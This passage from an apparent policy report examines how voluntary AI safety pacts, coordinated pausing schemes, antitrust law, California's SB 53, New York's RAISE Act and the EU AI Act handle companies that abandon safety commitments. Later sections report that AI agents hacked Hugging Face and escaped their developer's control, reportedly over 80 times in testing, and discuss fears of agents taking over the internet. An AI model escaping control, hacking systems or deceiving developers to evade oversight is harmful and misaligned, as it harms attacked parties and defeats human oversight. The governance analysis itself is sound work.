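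The leading AI developers are few enough to inspect one another in this way, but they have less incentive to do so than nuclear operators do. A company that skips a safety test might gain a valuable lead over its rivals, whereas a nuclear operator could not take over the national electricity market by neglecting safety. A serious AI accident might bring restrictions on the whole industry, or it might only send the responsible company's customers to a competitor. AI companies would have the nuclear operators' reason to police one another only if they expected an accident at any one of them to harm them all.

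INPO's confidentiality would also have a drawback in AI. In nuclear power, it encourages operators to be candid with inspectors, and the regulator can still examine the plants itself. If AI companies moved their safety assessments into a similar confidential body without a strong regulator behind it, outsiders would lose the public documents that reveal most rollbacks.

### Twitter leaves the EU's disinformation code

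Twitter left the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023, the clearest formal withdrawal by a technology company. The code dated from 2018, and a stronger 2022 version had 34 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. Its commitments included cutting off advertising revenue for disinformation, working with fact-checkers and publishing regular reports, and each signatory chose which ones to accept.

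Twitter had stopped doing some of this before it formally withdrew. In February 2023, the European Commission criticised Twitter's first report under the new edition for lacking data and information on its work with fact-checkers. Elon Musk had bought the company four months earlier and cut its staff heavily.

Leaving freed Twitter from the code's reporting duties and its specific promises about fact-checking, but not from the Digital Services Act, an EU law whose strictest rules applied to the largest platforms from late August 2023. "You can run but you can't hide", wrote Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible. The act required Twitter to assess and reduce the risks its service posed to society, including from disinformation, to submit to annual audits, and to give researchers access to data. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

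The Commission began investigating the company, by then called X, in December 2023. Two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue verification ticks, keeping an inadequate register of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. The fine did not penalise X for leaving the code, and X could have been just as liable had it stayed.

It is hard to tell whether the remaining signatories behaved better. A pilot study of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, published in September 2023, found the highest rate of disinformation on X. But X's policies had changed under its new owner long before it withdrew, so the comparison does not show what effect leaving had.

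In February 2025, the Commission and the national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. Signing is still voluntary, but auditors now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have accepted, and regulators can use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has reduced its risks.

Some signatories reduced their commitments as the change approached. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments and would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, but it remained a signatory. A list of members would show Twitter's exit but not Google's partial withdrawal, even though both companies gave up commitments on the same subject.

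This case is in some respects more similar to AI than the industrial ones are, because it involves fast-changing products and a few large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. It also suggests that a company under new ownership can abandon a commitment within months. The EU's AI code is also backed by a law, but a company that left a purely voluntary AI pact might not be subject to one.

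### The Paris Agreement's notice period

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, a country could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and then had to wait another year to leave. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017, but the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. The new government rejoined within four months of the withdrawal.

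The second withdrawal was much faster because the three-year bar had expired. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026. That month, Trump also ordered withdrawal from the underlying United Nations climate convention, which could make another return harder.

The Paris Agreement's notice period delayed the United States' legal exit but did not make the country keep its commitments in the meantime. When Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017, he said the United States would stop carrying out the agreement that same day, including its emissions target and its payments to a fund for poorer countries. It then remained a member for more than three years while openly declining to do what it had promised.

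The Paris Agreement imposed no penalty for leaving. No other country withdrew after the United States first left, and none had withdrawn by the time its second exit took effect. Argentina called its negotiators home from a climate summit in November 2024 but stayed in the agreement.

The other countries stayed, which fits Barrett's prediction that many members will continue after one leaves. But staying does not show that they were making great sacrifices, since each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nearly 200 countries were due to submit new targets by February 2025, but only about a dozen did so on time. Many of the rest submitted theirs later.

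The leading AI developers are in such a close race that a pact requiring a year's notice to leave would look strict. The notice period would also give rivals time to respond and governments time to intervene. But if a company could stop keeping its promises on the day it gave notice, as the United States did, the delay would do little more than keep it on the list of members for another year. The pact would therefore need a way to check that the company kept its promises until its last day as a member, and a penalty if it did not.

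The American exits are weaker evidence about how AI companies would respond to a rival's departure. Other countries could keep cutting emissions without fearing that the United States would gain a permanent technological lead by leaving, but an AI company might fear this if its strongest competitor left a pact.

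## Can rival AI companies hold one another to a pact?

AI companies have joined industry bodies and signed an accord at the White House, but no company is known to have been punished under these pacts for breaking a commitment. In 2026, many industry leaders asked for a stronger pact that would let all frontier developers slow down together. The developers would have to agree on when to stop, check that everyone had stopped, and avoid breaking competition law, which is meant to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back.

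### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

The four founders of the Frontier Model Forum required any company that joined to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to take part in the Forum's projects and help support it. They did not require members to adopt capability thresholds or accept inspections. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

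The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, so it depends on the companies it would have to discipline. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, also depended on its members, but a regulator backed it and it could inspect every plant.

The most useful agreement among members is to share warnings. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement covering flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attacks on models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. If Alder discovers a trick that gets past its filters on biological weapons, it can tell Birch privately before criminals try the same trick on Birch's model. Birch does not have to pause anything when it receives the warning.

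The founders' announcement of the Forum's launch has no terms on resignation, expulsion or sanctions. They said they would draw up a charter, but the Forum does not appear to have published rules on how a member leaves or is removed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened pledges to stop at a danger threshold, and the Forum is not known to have responded.

A company that resigned would lose the private warnings and its influence over the Forum's guidance, although it could still read whatever the Forum published. The other members would probably carry on without it. Both losses in the staying condition, the one from leaving and the one from the pact's collapse, are therefore small. The Forum can help companies that already want to be careful, but it has little power to make other companies careful.

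### Two departures from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, an older body, has publicly lost members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016 to work out good practice with universities and campaign groups. Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in 2018 and let its membership lapse in 2020. Relations between the United States and China were getting worse at the time, but a company may also stop paying a membership fee to save money in a bad year.

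Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020, saying publicly that it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now was also campaigning for a ban on facial recognition and similar technology where it enables mass surveillance.

The two departures show what a pact can lose when a member leaves. Neither organisation left to escape a safety rule, because the Partnership had no demanding ones. Access Now's resignation drew attention to its complaint but left the companies with one fewer critic inside the organisation, as Hirschman's work on exit would suggest. Baidu's departure removed a rare link between American and Chinese developers, and that loss became more important once American companies began to say they would pause only if Chinese companies did too.

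### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI, according to *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (Martinez, 2026).

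The Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has four layers of controls and audits, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies adopt controls to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and they give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders assess the controls, and an independent board committee reviews internal reports on how well they work.

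The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and left room for Congress to turn the commitments into law later, Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported. The Accord has no penalty and no enforcer. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

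Outside assessment is better than a promise that nobody checks, but the requirements for it are broad, and each company is assessed separately. Google has no right to see Meta's audit, so it cannot know whether Meta has kept its word. The regular meetings could partly make up for this if chief executives had to explain their results to one another, as they do at INPO.

Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the list, although both belong to the Forum and signed the Seoul commitments. It is unclear whether they declined or were never asked. They run two of the largest cloud computing services, which other developers rent to train their models, so they could have made it harder for a signatory to break its word. No European or Chinese developer is on the list either.

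Two months is a short time to judge the signatories. OpenAI ended its second pause two days after signing, and in November it published an account of its new training practices. Anthropic delayed its next model, but Amodei presented the delay as unilateral, so it is poor evidence that the Accord changed the company's behavior. Much less is known about whether Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have set up the promised audits and board committees. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters after the meeting that the Accord was not "the only thing we will ever do".

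### The calls to slow down together

The Accord does not limit how fast its signatories develop AI, though many senior people at those companies had been discussing such a limit since the summer. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make models improve faster than anyone could understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

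The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, which they said the world did not yet have. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Their signatures showed widespread support among the rivals for having the option of a slowdown, but did not commit any company to using it.

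John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He wanted the companies to go further, and hoped they would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. If the leaders of Alder and Birch all privately favour a slowdown but think the other company would exploit it, both companies may keep racing. A public statement can show them that they agree, but each would still have to worry about what the other would do once a valuable model was ready.

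In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, though it would be hard to verify. The order is flexible, and Amodei expected some steps to be much harder than others.

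Amodei had two reasons for proposing this. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

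The plan would let training continue but give companies time to align and protect each model, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had done so. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. It did not promise to limit its own rate of progress. Amodei said some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

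Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported slowing down, which gave the idea the backing of three of the most important competitors. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their support conditional on a verified stop by rivals in several countries, including China, so they could back a pause for years without having to start one.

### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed design for such a pact is three years older than these calls. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for all frontier developers to stop when one of them finds a dangerous ability. Suppose Alder's newest model turns out to be able to plan and carry out a major cyberattack:

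1. An evaluator tests the model and finds that it has failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities.
2. Alder stops training the model and does not release it. It also stops developing similar models, limits access to any that it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. Alder, an auditor or a regulator informs the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
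4. Alder isolates the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards. The other developers improve their own safeguards where necessary.
5. Each company resumes work only once its models pass a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A company that discovers a danger loses less under this scheme than under a promise it makes alone. Because its rivals stop too, Alder loses revenue from the delay but does not fall behind them. Its staff therefore have less reason to avoid finding a danger than Anthropic's staff had under the old pledge.

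In August 2026, OpenAI paused only its own training because of Astra. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test would have obliged Anthropic, Google and the others to stop work on similar models as well. Anthropic's delay came more than three months later.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can hold a company to it.

| Version | Who decides when work resumes | Who enforces the pause |
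|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Contract among developers | The developers together | The other developers, through contractual penalties |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | The regulator, advised by the auditor | The regulator, through investigations and fines |

In the voluntary version, nobody has promised anything, so a company can leave without taking any formal step. It might skip the tests, choose easy ones, or keep the results to itself. Developers are supposed to publish their test results before releasing a model, so that outside researchers can raise concerns and pressure them to stop. Alaga and Schuett think this pressure would be weaker than money, prestige or national interest when the stakes were high. It might also fade if pauses were rare and media attention shifted.

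Under a contract, developers promise to have outsiders test their models, to notify one another of failures, and to pause. An independent arbitrator settles disputes. The most obvious way out is to break the contract and pay the penalty. Suppose a developer, Alder, would earn $2 billion by releasing a model during a pause, and the penalty is $500 million. Releasing it would leave Alder $1.5 billion better off, unless the damage to its reputation cost more than that. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. If the penalty were 15% of Alder's $20 billion revenue, Alder would have to pay $3 billion and would lose $1 billion by breaking the contract.

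However, a penalty that large might not survive a legal challenge. American courts can refuse to enforce a sum set in a contract if it is out of proportion to the loss the breach causes, and it would be hard to calculate what Birch loses when Alder releases a dangerous model early.

A company could also stay in the contract but argue that the pause does not apply to it. Alder knows that its own model has failed, but Birch has to decide whether its model is "similar", which could depend on design, size, training data or computing power. Alaga and Schuett leave the definition for later research. If Birch makes the decision itself, it can escape the pause by reinterpreting the contract, much as OpenAI and xAI are alleged to have done with their own frameworks.

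A shared auditor would test every member's models, tell the other members when a model fails, and decide when they may resume. That would remove much of Birch's freedom to interpret the rules in its own favour. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept.

A company could still end its contract with the auditor, hide a model, or release one that differs from the model it submitted. OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that outside evaluators had tested. An auditor could look for such differences by comparing the two models' answers to a secret set of questions, or by asking the company that provides the computing power to confirm that the weights match. But developers often update a model after release, so the auditor would have to keep checking.

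Developers might also choose different auditors, which would make the scheme easier to join but harder to enforce. The auditors would have to agree on what counts as a failure. A company that was behind might use a strict auditor to trigger a pause and catch up, and a leading company could falsely report a danger to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since many employees would have to cooperate in such a deception.

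If the law required a pause, a company could not leave by cancelling a contract or paying a fee to its rivals. It could still lobby to weaken the law or benefit from a regulator reluctant to enforce it. Alaga and Schuett ultimately favour a legal requirement but worry that passing one would take too long.

As an intermediate step, they also recommended that the Frontier Model Forum make a commitment to pause a condition of membership. Each member would promise the Forum to report a failed test and to pause when the Forum passed on another member's report. The employees wrote in their July 2026 statement that tools for pacing the whole frontier did not yet exist, which suggests that no such system was operating by then.

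Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, because nobody had tried it. They also warn that companies that spend a pause improving their training methods on small models could make a sudden leap when they return to large ones. A pact that stopped only the largest training runs might then delay progress briefly and make it more abrupt.

### What competition law allows

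A joint pause is legally difficult because it is an agreement among competitors to produce less, at least for a time. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. When Jensen Huang said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one", he meant that they were working together on safety. Agreeing to move together on prices or output would probably be illegal.

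Without such an agreement, Alder and Birch may still each decide independently to pause at the same threshold. They can also help write safety standards, warn each other about security flaws, and use the same auditor. When companies share a warning, Alaga and Schuett advise them to leave out commercially sensitive details and not to discuss whether they plan to pause.

Companies run a much greater risk if they agree on when to release models, how much computing power to use, or what to charge. Alaga and Schuett also warn companies not to retaliate against developers that stay outside the pact, which limits what it can do about free riders. In the theoretical model of a ten-company industry, the company that leaves does best because the others continue to hold back. Its rivals might deter it from leaving by refusing to share services or technology, but a joint boycott could be illegal.

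A good motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition and that the society could not reopen the question. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a pause on the grounds that a race is dangerous.

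Alaga and Schuett expect that separate agreements with a third party, such as the Forum, would avoid the problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. Using an intermediary reduces the legal risk but does not remove it. American courts have sometimes found an unlawful agreement among rivals that dealt only with the same intermediary, if each knew that the others were accepting the same terms. Every company in a coordinated pause would know this, since the others' participation is its reason for joining.

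In theory, a promise to stop influences a rival only if it depends on what the rival does, so conditional promises would be the most useful kind against a race. But they also carry the most legal risk, because a competition authority may see a public offer to hold back if a rival does the same as an invitation to collude.

Government permission could take several forms. The US Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, but customers or competitors could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act is a precedent, as it gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they acted under a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. President Trump's signature on the Accord does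 not provide this kind of exemption.

With permission, companies could openly discuss how long to pause and which models to include, and they could sign a contract that a court would enforce. Without permission, Alder might escape a penalty by arguing that the contract was illegal from the start. Even with American permission, companies would have to show in Europe that the agreement's benefits outweighed the harm to competition and that a milder restriction could not achieve the same benefits.

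Permission alone would not make anyone join or stay. Granting it too broadly would also be risky, because a few large developers could use a safety pact to delay smaller rivals or keep prices high. A government could reduce this risk by allowing the companies to agree only on specified safety measures, for a limited time, and with its officials present.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a competition with no time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Without requiring a pact, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

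If Birch is leading and believes that Alder will keep this promise, Birch has less reason to rush, even though it has promised nothing in return, because Alder will stop chasing it. Birch could then take another six months over its safety tests.

The Charter's wording lets OpenAI avoid its promise to help a rival by deciding that the rival does not share its values, is not careful enough, or is not close enough to AGI. The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI is not known to have applied the promise to any rival. In a close race, it could also sincerely believe that it was ahead and that the duty to help therefore fell on someone else.

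Keeping the promise would be much harder in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI now has a large business and investors who expect it to compete. Competition authorities would also take an interest in an agreement by which one leading developer stopped competing with another and gave it staff, computing power or research. So a company could need a government's permission to carry out even a promise it had made alone.

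### Do pacts prepare the way for law or replace it?

Supporters of industry pacts argue that the pacts create shared expectations. Once six companies have accepted outside audits, any of them will find it harder to claim that audits are impossible, and lawmakers have something to build on. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) described the Accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions unanswered.

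Earlier commitments give this view some support, since California required safety frameworks by law only after companies had begun publishing them voluntarily. Those promises gave legislators a working example, though the sequence does not prove that they led to the law.

Critics fear that a pact lets governments and companies claim they have dealt with a problem. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that AI's harms could be reduced only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a fundamental change in the race between developers.

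The Accord probably did not cause the lack of a federal law, because President Trump already opposed one and Congress was already deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Duball does not report him citing the Accord as a reason for not acting. The Accord may affect the politics more gradually, since a president who opposes legislation can now point to a signed document, and a legislator who wants to wait can ask for time to see whether it works.

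Signing also hasn't stopped companies from asking for legislation. Anthropic, for example, kept campaigning for a federal law after it signed. Whether a pact delays legislation seems to depend on how its members use it. Congress will have better evidence for writing a law if they publish their audits and admit where the Accord falls short. But if they mention the Accord only when someone proposes a law, it will delay legislation, as critics say.

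## What changes when a voluntary promise is written into law?

A law can require a company to keep the promises it has chosen to make, or it can set a minimum that applies regardless of what the company has promised. California's law on frontier models mostly takes the first approach, and the EU's takes the second. The US federal government has no law of either kind, but it put heavy pressure on developers in 2026.

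### California enforces the company's own framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Because the threshold is a fixed number, a developer cannot escape the law just by falling behind its rivals, as it might under some of the voluntary pledges. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025).

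The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must:

1. publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from using its models internally;
2. follow that framework;
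3. review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
4. publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
5. tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

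Only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking these rules. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that omits one safeguard from three models has committed one violation or three. It also gives no official the power to block a release.

In the law's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. This is fairly direct evidence that the voluntary promises helped shape the law.

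*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind the law: because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Without that capacity, the state would mostly have to take companies at their word.

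### Which kinds of exit the law catches

A company can still rewrite its framework under SB 53. The law requires it to justify the change but sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, the most prominent rollback on record, would have satisfied the law's rule on changes because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons straight away.

A company takes a greater risk by quietly rolling back a promise once the law covers it. OpenAI left a change to its tests of fine-tuned models out of its change log. Under SB 53, a company that did the same with a material change to a covered framework could be fined for failing to publish a justification.

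The 30-day limit leaves a gap. Suppose Alder drops its promise of a month of outside testing on 1 March, releases a model without that testing on 2 March, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 30 March. For four weeks the public would read a promise that no longer applied. Alder would have to avoid misleading anyone about its compliance during that time, and its release report would have to describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but it could still argue that it had met every deadline.

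SB 53 also makes it easier for outsiders to challenge a company's reinterpretation of its framework. The Attorney General can argue for a different reading in court, so the company no longer has the final say on what the framework means. But a court can only enforce what the text requires. If Alder writes that it will "strive" to bring in outside testers, or use them "where appropriate", the court may have very little to enforce.

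A late safety report is easier to prove because SB 53 requires the report no later than the model's release. A delay like Google's with the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro could now break the law. The law makes an exception when a company shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a company would struggle to describe a public launch that way.

The law relies on employees to report the failures that only insiders can see, which are the hardest to catch. A developer may not punish staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the Attorney General that it has broken the law, and a large developer must give them an anonymous channel for reporting problems internally. These rules raise *q*, the chance of detection in the staying condition. The protection would not have helped much with OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power for safety research, because the company made that promise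 in an announcement and not in a framework.

The fine is small relative to revenue. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, and 0.005% for Alder, which has revenue of $20 billion. If Alder could earn $2 billion by releasing a model early, no plausible number of violations would make the fines exceed the gain. SB 53 can deter a breach mainly through the other consequences of a penalty, such as publicity, legal costs and an official finding that the company did not do what it said.

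### The disputed coding model

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the dispute over one row of its framework. The Midas Project alleged that the missing misalignment safeguards broke the new law, and OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI is a large developer, so the case would depend on what the framework required. If a court accepted the critics' reading of the table, OpenAI would have a weak defence, because it had disclosed that the safeguards were not in place. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the framework would require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and the court would then have to decide whether OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was good enough.

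SB 53 excuses a company's false or misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so OpenAI could still violate the law by honestly misreading its framework, though the violation would presumably be less serious and the fine smaller.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute easily. Before the release, it could have amended the row to say that the safeguards applied only to models with both abilities, then published a justification within 30 days. The same model would still have been released without the safeguards, but there would have been no violation, and the public would have had an earlier and clearer explanation.

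No official has announced a penalty or a finding over the February release.

In September, the Midas Project made further allegations, which look easier to prove. By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and none of the safety reports mentioned the tiers.

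OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project points out that that framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

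That omission could be a problem under SB 53, which counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law requires a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment made under the framework, along with the results. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI carried out the assessment and left out the tier or didn't carry it out at all. The missing tiers for manipulation make a weaker case because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation.

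### An attack that fell below the reporting threshold

The limits of California's SB 53 became clearer after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the attack met the law's reporting threshold.

A company could lose control of its models for days without having to file a report, because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Two of the definition's four parts require death or bodily injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke out through a security flaw, which is not obviously deception, and no one was hurt.

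Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener told Pho's paper that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or seen that stricter rules were coming and preferred to help write them, or both.

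California acted mainly through laws other than SB 53. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The state sued in November. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

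The complaint nevertheless accuses OpenAI of something close to what SB 53 forbids. It alleges that the company assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that the company has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

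If the figure of more than 80 is right, it strongly supports a lower reporting threshold. The state learned the number by investigating one attack that had become public, but a reporting rule could have provided it routinely.

### New York, and the attempt to override the states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have to implement, publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so the central duty is the same as in California.

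The legislature first passed a tougher version. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to changes, and she signed those changes in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law now uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, a tenth of the original amounts.

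New York's law is still stricter in one way that matters for exit. It gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could issue a rule on a disputed term, such as what counts as a new model, without waiting for a lawsuit or a new law. That would leave companies less room to reinterpret their frameworks, though the office could also use its power timidly.

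Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid or persuade Congress to override it. Congress had shown little support for overriding state laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 was still in force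 in November 2026.

SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and to the terms of a federal contract that strictly conflict with it. In 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal replacement that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the recent state laws, including California's and New York's, into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. Developers nationwide would have to follow their frameworks, but no state could impose stricter rules, even if the federal ones turned out to be too weak.

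CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, despite the federal government's opposition, state and foreign rules are converging on the same basic requirement that companies publish and implement a safety framework.

### The EU's duties apply with or without a signature

In the EU, a developer has legal duties even if it has never promised anything. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

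These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Until formal European standards replace the Code, a company that signs it may rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

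Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but not with any measure in the Code that the Act does not require. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the rules would harm innovation. It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

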